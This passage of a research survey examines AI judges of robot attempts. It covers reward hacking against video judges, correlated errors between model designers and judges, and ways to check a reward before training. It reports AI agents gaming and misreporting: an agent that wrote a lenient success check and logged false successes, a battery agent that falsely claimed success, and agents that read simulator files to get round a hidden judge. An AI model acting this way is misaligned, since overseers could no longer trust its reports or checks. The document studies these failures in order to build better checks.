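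Language models now write success checks as well as rewards. In SEAR, another benchmark covered in the survey, a coding agent had to build its own test of whether a robot had put an object in the right place. The agent adjusted the test using 16 attempts. The test then marked 699 later attempts as successful and was wrong in 91 percent of them. Each time, the attempt ended and the agent stored the success in memory as a fact. That run scored 4.6 percent overall, while two other runs with the same setup scored 15.5 and 23.6 percent.

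## Experiments on judges of robot behaviour

The coding agent in SEAR judged attempts with a program it had written. Many robotics researchers instead show a vision-language model the instruction and a video of the attempt, and ask whether the robot succeeded. Tests of these video judges show what happens when a robot trains on a judge's mistakes. Self-alignment's judge, GPT-4, is given lines of feature values and no images, so the tests don't show how often it misranks those lines.

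### Verdicts on recorded attempts

The simplest test of a judge uses recordings whose outcomes are already known. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which used real robots. About three quarters of the failures had happened naturally, whereas most earlier benchmarks used failures that researchers had staged or edited.

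The team measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes that the judge accepts and the share of failures that it rejects. A judge that guesses at random or always gives the same answer scores 0.5.

| Model | Type | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General-purpose | 0.77 |
| Gemma-4-31B | General-purpose | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | General-purpose | 0.69 |
| Guardian | Trained to judge robots | 0.63 |
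| RoboReward-8B | Trained to judge robots | 0.62 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Trained to judge robots | 0.50 |

The five models trained to judge robots did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. They also did worse than the models they were built from.

Scores depended mostly on what the judge had to detect. The models were reliable when the outcome could be judged by which object had moved, but close to chance when it depended on whether two things had touched. None exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks with a lot of contact. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer that the robot had succeeded. Longer reasoning didn't help, and wrong answers tended to have longer reasoning. Cropping the video to the region that decided the outcome raised the best model's score by about 0.02. Newer models may do better than Gemini 3 Flash, from 2025, but they still can't observe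 contact that the camera didn't record.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) asked models for a progress score from 1 to 5 instead of a yes-or-no verdict. In their simulated experiments, learned progress scores trained policies nearly as well as the true reward did, while learned yes-or-no verdicts did much worse. Public robot recordings mostly show successes, so the team created failures by pairing videos with the wrong instructions or cutting them off early. They trained two models on about 45,000 scored episodes, then compared 22 models on 2,831 other episodes whose scores people had checked. No model did well on every task, but the team's two ranked first and fourth overall.

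The larger of the two models, RoboReward-8B, also provided rewards for training real robots. Its rewards worked better than those from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, but not as well as rewards from people. Its modest score on FailBench may reflect the difference between the two benchmarks. RoboReward's benchmark comes from the same datasets as its training data, with failures made in the same ways, while FailBench draws on many other sources.

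### Why false positives matter more in training

A judge can reject a success, which is a false negative, or accept a failure, which is a false positive. Balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight. In training, a false negative usually slows learning, but a false positive can teach the robot to do something other than the intended task.

A judge that accepted 90 percent of successes and 36 percent of failures would have a balanced accuracy of 0.77, equal to the best score on FailBench. If a new policy succeeded in 50 of 1,000 attempts, this judge would reward 45 successes and 342 failures.

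The harm depends on which failures these are. If the judge accepts failures at random, a policy with success rate $s$ earns an average reward of

$$0.9s + 0.36(1-s) = 0.36 + 0.54s$$

Reward still rises with the success rate, so the false positives only add noise. But suppose the judge accepts every failure in which the arm hides the drawer from the camera, but no other failures. If these make up 36 percent of failures, the balanced accuracy is still 0.77. Hiding the drawer then earns 1 point every time, while opening it earns 0.9 on average, so the policy with the highest expected reward never opens the drawer.

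### Predicted success without real success

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used the vision-language model Qwen3-VL as the only source of reward in a simulated nut-assembly task. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model often classified the attempt as successful while the robot was still picking up the nut.

Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction given to the judge before training begins. It starts from a few demonstrations of the task, three in the simulated experiments. Cutting each demonstration off after every step turns one success into many clips of an unfinished task. A second model sees some of the judge's mistakes on these clips and proposes a new instruction. Demo2Reward keeps the new wording if it improves the score

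$$\text{share of failures rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of successes accepted}$$

The small factor makes false positives a hundred times as costly as false negatives. For a task in which the robot had to pick up a can and place it, the results were:

| Instruction | Failures accepted | Successes accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.1% | 100% | 0.749 |
| Rewritten | 0% | 68.8% | 1.007 |
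| Any wording that makes the judge reject everything | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |

As the last row shows, a judge that rejects everything scores almost as well as the rewritten instruction, even though it is useless for training. A search that reaches a wording that makes the judge reject everything rarely moves on to a better one, so Gumbsch and colleagues ran ten searches and kept the best result.

Policies trained with the rewritten instructions generally did better than those trained with the originals. In a test where a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, they succeeded about as often as policies trained on a hand-defined success criterion. But Demo2Reward tests each instruction only on clips from successful demonstrations. These include unfinished attempts but none of the tricks a robot might discover, so a judge could reject every clip under a given instruction and still accept a trick.

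The clips stayed the same throughout the search, so rewording the instructions was enough to change many verdicts. Some of the instructions that did this were false, such as one that called a blue stick red.

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on 40 tasks, most of them simulated. Each robot started with random movements, and its only reward was the judge's estimate of its progress. For every task, the team compared this estimate with the robot's real success.

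When GPT-5 and Gemini models were the judges, they reported high progress on many of the failed tasks despite almost no real success. The team's own judge, SOLE-R1, describes what has changed in the video before it gives a progress score. When robots trained with SOLE-R1 failed, the reported progress was usually low too. These robots had too little guidance to learn the task, but had not learned to fool the judge. SOLE-R1 trained robots to succeed at least half the time on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini.

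Schroeder and colleagues also reviewed 100 rollouts by hand and sorted the failures by their main cause. Mistakenly seeing success was the main cause of 42 percent of GPT-5's failures and 9 percent of SOLE-R1's. Some judges mistook an object hidden from view for one the robot had lifted, or thought a gripper was holding an object when it was only near it. SOLE-R1's most common error was missing a brief contact or change, which caused 34 percent of its failures. These percentages are rough because the 100 rollouts were spread across all the judges.

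SOLE-R1's training data included videos in which the robot made random mistakes. When the team trained a version on expert videos, with some segments reversed to imitate failure, robots learned much more often to get high rewards from it without completing the task. Reversed videos show a task being undone, but not the many ways a robot can nearly complete it but fail.

### The wrong drawer

Measuring true success would have revealed the problem in the nut task, but in the drawer task that Luo and colleagues used to test Robometer, true success and wrong-drawer failures rose together.

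The simulated robot had to open the middle drawer, and the upper one was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out.

After learning from demonstrations, the policy succeeded 17.2 percent of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1 percent of the time. The team then trained it by reinforcement learning for 40 rounds of 126 attempts. In one set of runs, the reward was the probability of success that Robometer estimated from eight video frames. A second set used RoboReward-8B's score. A control set used the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened.

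| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The control used the same starting policy, training algorithm and number of attempts, so the learned rewards must have caused the extra wrong-drawer failures. Both outcomes rose in all five Robometer runs used for the table and in three repeat runs.

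Robometer recommends a different way to use its model, which penalises the robot for each step and ends the attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. This doesn't help in the drawer attempts that Luo and colleagues examined, where 89 percent of wrong-drawer failures passed the threshold, compared with 73 percent of successes. Training on the recommended reward raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 11.1 percentage points and the success rate by only 5.7.

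The team then ran the trained policies, without further training, on a real Franka Research 3 robot arm with a cabinet that matched the simulated one. They ran 120 trials for each condition.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer 14.2 percentage points more often than the completion policies. The 95 percent interval is about 4 to 25 points, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

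The cause appears to be that Robometer recognises the opening of a drawer but not which drawer the instruction means. Luo and colleagues rescored a set of recordings with the instruction changed to "open the top drawer". This should have reversed the ranking, but the average score for opening the middle drawer rose from 0.68 to 0.75, and the average for the top drawer fell slightly, from 0.62 to 0.60. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, both averages dropped to almost zero.

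A judge can therefore react too much or too little to wording. Qwen3-VL changed its verdicts even though the goal stayed the same, and Robometer hardly changed its scores when the goal was different. Neither experiment measures how often a plain paraphrase changes a verdict, because Demo2Reward's new instructions also added conditions.

### Why both outcomes became more common

Reinforcement learning often limits how far a policy can move from its starting point. In an idealised version, training chooses a probability $p_i$ for each possible rollout so as to maximise

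$$\sum_i p_i r_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the rollout's reward and $q_i$ is its probability under the initial policy. The second sum, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the initial one. The number $k$ sets the strength of training, and a larger $k$ means a smaller penalty for moving away from the initial policy.

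The probabilities must add up to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $p_i$ therefore equals the same constant $c$:

$$r_i - \frac{1}{k}\left(\log\frac{p_i}{q_i} + 1\right) = c$$

Solving for $p_i$ gives

$$p_i = \frac{q_i\,e^{k r_i}}{\sum_j q_j\,e^{k r_j}}$$

In words, training multiplies each rollout's initial probability by the exponential of its scaled reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

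Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to $k$ shows how a rollout's share changes as training gets stronger:

$$\frac{d \log p_i}{dk} = r_i - \bar r$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the current policy. A rollout becomes more common as long as it scores above that average. A wrong-drawer failure can therefore spread even if it scores lower than a success.

For the initial policy, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 over all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. Suppose every attempt gets exactly the average score for its outcome, and let $k$ be 2. The three initial shares become

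- success: 0.172 × $e^{1.28}$ ≈ 0.62
- wrong drawer: 0.141 × $e^{1.22}$ ≈ 0.48
- other failures: 0.687 × $e^{0.36}$ ≈ 0.98

These add up to 2.08, and dividing by that total gives the second row of the table.

| Strength of training, $k$ | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 2 | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| 10 | 61% | 37% | 2% |
| 100 | 96% | 4% | 0% |

The row for $k = 2$ is close to the simulator result, in which training on Robometer ended with 27 percent successes and 25 percent wrong-drawer failures. At first, both outcomes become more common as low-scoring failures become rarer. Once the low-scoring failures are nearly gone, the average reward rises above 0.61 and wrong-drawer failures decline.

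That decline depends on a difference of 0.03 between two averages. For another initial policy Luo and colleagues tested, the average scores were 0.63 for successes and 0.70 for wrong-drawer failures. With those scores, strong training leaves almost only wrong-drawer failures. Something similar happened when the policy could choose only among 24 fixed patterns of movement noise. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4.

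The formula only reweights behaviours the policy already shows, while real training can also produce new ones. Its predictions are most accurate in the restricted experiments with 24 patterns. Across 26 combinations of task, reward and algorithm, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. These failures clearly increased in 11 of the 29 combinations that the team evaluated.

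### How a good overall score hid the fault

Researchers often summarise a judge's accuracy with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and a random one has an AUROC of 0.5.

Robometer's 85 percent on the initial policy's attempts is a figure of this kind. It averages the AUROC against 72 wrong-drawer failures with the AUROC against 352 other failures:

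$$\frac{72}{424} \times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424} \times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, its overall AUROC would have been 0.76.

Measuring AUROC only between successes and wrong-drawer failures is not enough either. In the restricted drawer experiments with Robometer, this AUROC had a correlation of only 0.10 with the change in wrong-drawer failures. The amount by which wrong-drawer failures outscored the average attempt had a correlation of 0.80 with that change, as the formula suggests.

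### A check before training

The formula needs only the initial policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues use it to test a reward before training. They run the initial policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score every attempt with the reward. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they would replace, the researchers expect training to make these failures more common.

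In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other attempt, so its score is compared with the overall average. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block while a similar cube stood nearby. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube mostly replaced stacking the right one, and the team compared the scores of those two outcomes instead. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks when the cube came from one of the two positions. The team predicted trouble when the wrong cube stood in that position, and wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent. In two other arrangements they predicted no trouble, and wrong stacks fell from 18 percent to zero.

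The check was correct in all nine sets of training runs, and the team had made seven of the predictions before training. It needs between 120 and 512 attempts, while one training run needs 5,040. If there is no simulator, a person can label the videos. On the real robot, Robometer gave the initial policy's wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all trials, so the check would have given a warning there too.

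The method works only for failures that someone has thought to label and that the initial policy already produces. If a trick appears in one attempt in 1,000, a sample of 512 attempts has a 60 percent chance of missing it.

### Putting the other drawers back

Gentler training only delays the problems that the check predicts. Luo and colleagues instead changed the images that Robometer receives. After each attempt, they restored the simulator's state at each of the eight frames, returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, and rendered the images again. If the robot opened the upper drawer and the instruction didn't name it, the new images show that drawer closed, and the robot appears to have pulled on nothing.

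This reduced the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, and that of successes only from 0.64 to 0.61. The overall average was 0.27, so the check predicted no increase. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as training on the completion signal did. On the real robot, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials. In the stacking task, success rose from 19 to 82 percent and wrong stacks disappeared.

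Rendering the images again without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than a millimetre, made training fail because nearly every success also nudged another drawer and so earned no reward.

The repair requires a simulator and a list of the objects named in the instruction. It also hides side effects. A robot that opens the middle drawer but also pulls out the upper one looks perfect in the edited images. The share of attempts that opened the upper drawer, including successful ones, still rose by 4.7 points, though the completion signal produced almost the same increase.

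### Accuracy on fixed data and reliability under training

*FailBench* and the drawer experiment test different things. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 150 methods of judging robots and found three ways that researchers validate a judge. They measure how well it agrees with labels on a fixed set of attempts, how well a policy trained on its scores performs, or how it behaves when something searches for inputs it scores wrongly. The survey also found that judgments that need few resources and are available at any moment tend to be less trustworthy than slow ones that need many.

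A judge that does well on fixed data may still be unreliable in training, because training changes the data. Wan and colleagues explain this with conformal prediction, a method for attaching an error margin to any model's output. Suppose a judge's progress scores are within 0.1 of the truth on 95 percent of held-out attempts. The method then gives later scores a margin of 0.1, which is right about 95 percent of the time if the later attempts come from the same source as the held-out ones. A policy that trains on the judge breaks this condition, because it produces more of whatever scores well, including attempts that the judge overrates. In the drawer experiment, wrong-drawer failures rose from 14 to 25 percent of attempts, so an error rate measured beforehand would soon have been out of date.

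Accuracy on fixed data can still indicate how well a model's rewards will train a policy. In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues trained policies on rewards from an untrained model and from checkpoints saved during its training. The checkpoints that were more accurate on held-out attempts also produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Training had probably improved the model on most kinds of attempt at once, so average accuracy was a fair summary. In the drawer task, by contrast, Robometer's errors were concentrated in one kind of failure.

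Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 judges on 1,117 videos of real robots. Some videos showed movement with no effect, a wrong destination, or a result that the robot achieved and then lost. The best judges ranked whole attempts well enough to select or filter data. Their scores during an attempt were less reliable, because they tended to follow how far the attempt had advanced rather than the state of the task. No judge signalled that the camera view it needed was missing. Liang and colleagues conclude that the harder a policy optimises a judge's scores, the more accurate the judge must be.

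Self-alignment optimizes the policy less directly against its judge, because GPT-4's mistakes reach the policy only through the reward weights. GPT-4 also misses different things than a video judge does. If the text gives the position of the middle drawer, an attempt that opens the upper one appears as a failure, and GPT-4 has no reason to rank it highly. Video judges often miss contact, but GPT-4 can easily read it from the text when a feature records it.

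The exponential formula also applies to a weighted sum of features, so a self-aligned reward that agrees with GPT-4 on every pair can still make resting on the handle more common at first.

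## Studies of whether designer and judge make the same mistakes

A judge that is often wrong can still catch most of a designer's errors, as long as it goes wrong on different tasks. Suppose a designer misreads 10 percent of tasks. If the judge misses 20 percent of those errors, 2 percent of all tasks end up with an undetected error. If it misses 80 percent, the figure is 8 percent. In general,

$$P(\text{undetected error}) = P(\text{designer errs}) \times P(\text{judge misses it} \mid \text{designer errs})$$

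The judge's overall accuracy doesn't determine the second factor. The table compares two made-up judges on the same 1,000 tasks. The designer misreads 100 of the tasks, and each judge misreads 200.

| | Judge whose errors are unrelated to the designer's | Judge whose errors resemble the designer's |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong, so nothing is flagged | 20 | 80 |
| Only the designer wrong | 80 | 20 |
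| Only the judge wrong | 180 | 120 |
| Total disagreements | 260 | 140 |

Both judges are right 80 percent of the time, but the second misses four times as many errors. It also disagrees with the designer about half as often, so anyone who counted ranking discrepancies would trust the second pair more.

Yang and colleagues found specification gaming in 10.4 percent of Eureka's rewards, so a 10 percent error rate is realistic for a reward designer. Finding out what share of those errors a judge would miss is much harder.

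### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced the same problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several people separately write a program from the same specification, all the versions are run, and the majority's output counts as correct. Some engineers also proposed running two versions on many inputs and treating every matching output as right, so that they wouldn't have to work out the right answers. Self-alignment's ranking comparison relies on the same reasoning. Majority voting and output matching work well only if the versions fail independently.

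Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new tests and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

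Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. At these failure rates, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times if their failures had been unrelated. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. This second fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

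Knight and Leveson attributed these two faults to gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and numerical methods. They did not blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment. A shared teacher doesn't explain the faults either, because the common faults appeared at both universities.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), a partial replication by Hatton on a different problem also found that failures were not independent. Hatton later showed that using several versions can still make a system more reliable, and Knight and Leveson had drawn a similarly limited conclusion. Additional versions therefore help, but less than they would if their failures were independent.

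### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models learn from overlapping text, which is a reason to expect them to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured these shared mistakes on two public collections of multiple-choice results. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

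| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Part of the excess probably comes from the questions, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The cause doesn't matter to a designer who wants a second opinion, because a shared mistake is just as hard to detect whether it comes from a plausible wrong answer or from text that both models learned from.

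The researchers then estimated what makes two models more likely to choose the same wrong answer. On Hugging Face, a shared developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer raised it by only 2.2 points. Accuracy also mattered. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average chose the same wrong answer about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy did. On Hugging Face, the difference was 5 points.

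A judge from another company would therefore share somewhat fewer errors with the designer, but still far more than expected by chance. Even this reduction is not guaranteed, since one model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from ranking robot attempts. The study's third dataset is a little closer to that task, because 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.65. This probably overstates how much the models have in common, because the researchers measured the errors against a person's ratings. If the person rated one résumé oddly, every model appears to make the same error on it.

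Shared errors also distort a judge's verdicts. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This judge overrated nearly all the models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was stronger for models from the judge's own developer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure, which they call CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracies:

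$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{chance}}}{1 - c_{\text{chance}}}$$

A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than two unrelated models would, and 1 means complete agreement. In the made-up example, the designer is right 90 percent of the time and each judge 80 percent, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The first judge agrees with the designer on exactly 74 percent of tasks, which gives $\kappa = 0$. The second agrees on 86 percent, which gives $\kappa = 0.12/0.26$, or about 0.46. The full version of CAPA also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gave to each answer.

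In one study, nine models judged written answers to difficult questions without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51 percent on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent. With accuracy controlled for, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges.

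Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of the trend. They caution that these are correlations, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without also changing what it can do.

If the trend holds for robot tasks, a more accurate judge could leave more errors undetected. Suppose the designer misreads 10 percent of tasks. A judge that misreads 20 percent, independently of the designer, misses the designer's error in 2 percent of tasks. A more accurate judge misreads only 10 percent, but if the designer also misreads half of those, the judge misses the designer's error in 5 percent.

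### Nine judges, about two votes

A common response to unreliable judges is to use several. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated how many independent votes a panel of nine language models from seven model families is equivalent to. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority.

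The calculation rests on how much averaging reduces error. If each of $n$ judges has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\phi$, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1 + (n-1)\phi\big)$$

The average of $m$ independent judges has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\phi}$$

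The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18, independent ones. Adding more judges would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent judges approaches a limit of 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The models shared a tendency to see contradictions that people did not. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Better weighting of the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy the panel lost to correlated errors, even when the weights were set using the right answers.

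The same correlation would have a large effect in the opening example, where the designer misreads 10 percent of tasks and the judge 20 percent. The chance that both are wrong is

$$0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.391\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.8} \approx 0.067$$

so about 6.7 percent of tasks would have an undetected error, compared with 2 percent for unrelated errors. For R*'s five voting critic programs, the formula gives about 1.95 votes if their errors are equally correlated.

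### A different type of judge

Correlated errors might be specific to chatbots, which all work in much the same way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested another type of judge, called a decision model, which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The study compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three ordinary language models on 5,003 judgments of essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated.

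The decision models were often about as accurate as the language models and much cheaper, but they made the same mistakes. When Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0 percent of the time, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 percent. More expensive models from the same companies also made these errors.

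Combining the two types therefore gained little. When Rao and Callison-Burch kept Jev's confident verdicts and passed the rest to a language model, the combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when they chose the confidence threshold using the correct answers.

The two types may differ less than they seem, because the Decider is a version of Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, with additional training. Some of the shared errors may also come from the instructions. On six of the seven sets that used graded scales, Jev and all the language models gave lower ratings on average than people did, which could happen if the human raters followed unwritten conventions. Any judge that followed the written criteria would then make the same mistake. GPT-4's reading of "open the cabinet drawer" was a problem of this kind, and a clearer description helped.

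### One model as author and evaluator

In self-alignment, the designer and the judge are the same model. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studied a similar arrangement in essay writing. One copy of a model graded a student's college application essay against a rubric and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. The two copies repeated this for five rounds on each of 23 essays. Experienced human graders scored every version with the same rubric.

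With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the model's scores rose well above those of human graders. The graders thought the last revisions made the essays worse, but the model's scores stayed high. The model and the graders still agreed only on grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but both its scores and the human scores rose in the later rounds.

Using the same model as author and judge was not enough to cause the gap. A third copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without the earlier drafts and comments, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap was statistically significant when the author and the judge both saw one earlier round, larger when both saw three, and not significant when they saw different numbers of rounds. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way. They never paired two different models, so the experiment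 doesn't show how much using another model would have helped.

If the essay result carries over to robots, it is safer to keep the reward code out of the judge's prompt. Zeng and colleagues left it out, while Zeng and Xu included it. But leaving the code out also hides faults from the judge, such as the misnamed "alignment" term. It is unclear which effect matters more for robot rewards.

### Robot agents that write their own success checks

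Language models now write whole robot programs and often decide whether those programs have worked. Li and colleagues describe a study in which an agent used a machine to take apart electric vehicle batteries. In one configuration, the agent failed the harder task 13 times, and in 11 of those failures it falsely reported success. Its inventory listed screws as removed when they were still in place.

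In the SEAR run where 91 percent of the declared successes were false, the agent had adjusted its check using a small, unlucky sample of 16 attempts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAR*, explain that only three of the attempts were failures and that nothing moved in any of the three. A check that tested only for movement would have sorted all 16 correctly.

An independent judge doesn't solve the problem if the agent chooses its own tests. In SEAR's experiments on real robots, a separate evaluator judged images of the results, but the agents reset the scene between attempts themselves. Six practice runs each ended with ten successes in a row. When a person then set up ten new scenes for each resulting program, only one succeeded on all ten, and two succeeded on just four each.

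In one task, the robot had to push a T-shaped block into position. It had to turn the block by more than 90 degrees in 6 of the 10 scenes that a person arranged, but in only 10 of the 64 that Claude Opus 5 arranged for its own practice. The agent's program had little practice with hard starting positions, and the evaluator had few chances to see it fail.

Some systems separate the roles of designer and judge. SEAR's simulated tests use a judge that the agent cannot inspect and that does not use the agent's claims, although some agents still found ways to read object information from the simulator's files. *CodeActionBench* (2026), another benchmark for robot agents, records when an agent declares a task finished and compares that claim with a hidden check. In PyRUA-DataFarm, a system covered by Li and colleagues' survey, one role writes the success check and freezes it before another role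 writes the robot's program. An independent reviewer then examines every recorded attempt.

Hiding the check also prevents an agent from fitting its work to the check's mistakes. The survey describes an experiment on 16 tasks whose success criteria contradicted their instructions. One learner could read the criteria, and the other saw only whether each attempt passed. Robots that used the first learner's skills and notes passed 51.6 percent of tests, while those that used the second's passed 27.8 percent. When researchers rewrote the criteria to match the instructions and rescored the same attempts, the figures were 45.0 and 47.2 percent, so the first learner's advantage had come from meeting the faulty criteria.

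A more aggressive method is to look for faults directly. In Gym-Anything for Robotics, also in the survey, coding agents build simulations and a separate agent tries to break them using only movements the robot could make. The second agent found a real defect in about three quarters of 25 simulations. A judge that ranks ten ordinary attempts would find such defects only by luck.

### A better judge or better evidence

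One result from SEAR suggests that a different model can help even if it is weaker. Agents in the benchmark save code and notes from earlier tasks in a library. On 105 difficult simulated tasks, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 46.9 percent of the time without a library and 42.4 percent with its own. With a library written by Kimi-k3, it succeeded 55.7 percent of the time, although Kimi-k3 alone succeeded 30.1 percent of the time. In the failures that Wang and colleagues inspected, GPT-5.6-sol kept adjusting numbers from its own earlier tasks after they had stopped working. The experiment measures the value of another model's experience, so it doesn't show that another model would notice more errors as a judge.

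When a judge lacks the information that would reveal an error, providing that information seems to help more than using a better judge. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, changed only what a judge could see. In one of their examples, an assistant told a user that the passages it had retrieved did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When the judge also saw the passages, which included a price range, it flagged the error.

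They repeated this with three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. The table gives each judge's balanced accuracy at deciding whether statements in a benchmark follow from a source text. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| What the judge saw | Worst of the three judges | Best of the three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 0.565 | 0.587 |
| Statement and source | 0.775 | 0.795 |

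Switching judges changed the score by about 0.02, while adding the source changed it by about 0.2. The comparison favours evidence because the benchmark defines an error as a conflict with the source. A crushed drawer handle is a similar case. The misread drawer instruction is different because GPT-4 already had the drawer positions.

With only the most relevant 11 percent of the source, the judge found 98 percent of the errors that it found with the full text. It missed a few more errors when ten irrelevant documents surrounded the source. This supports giving a judge of robot attempts a short summary of the motion before trying the full record of every step.

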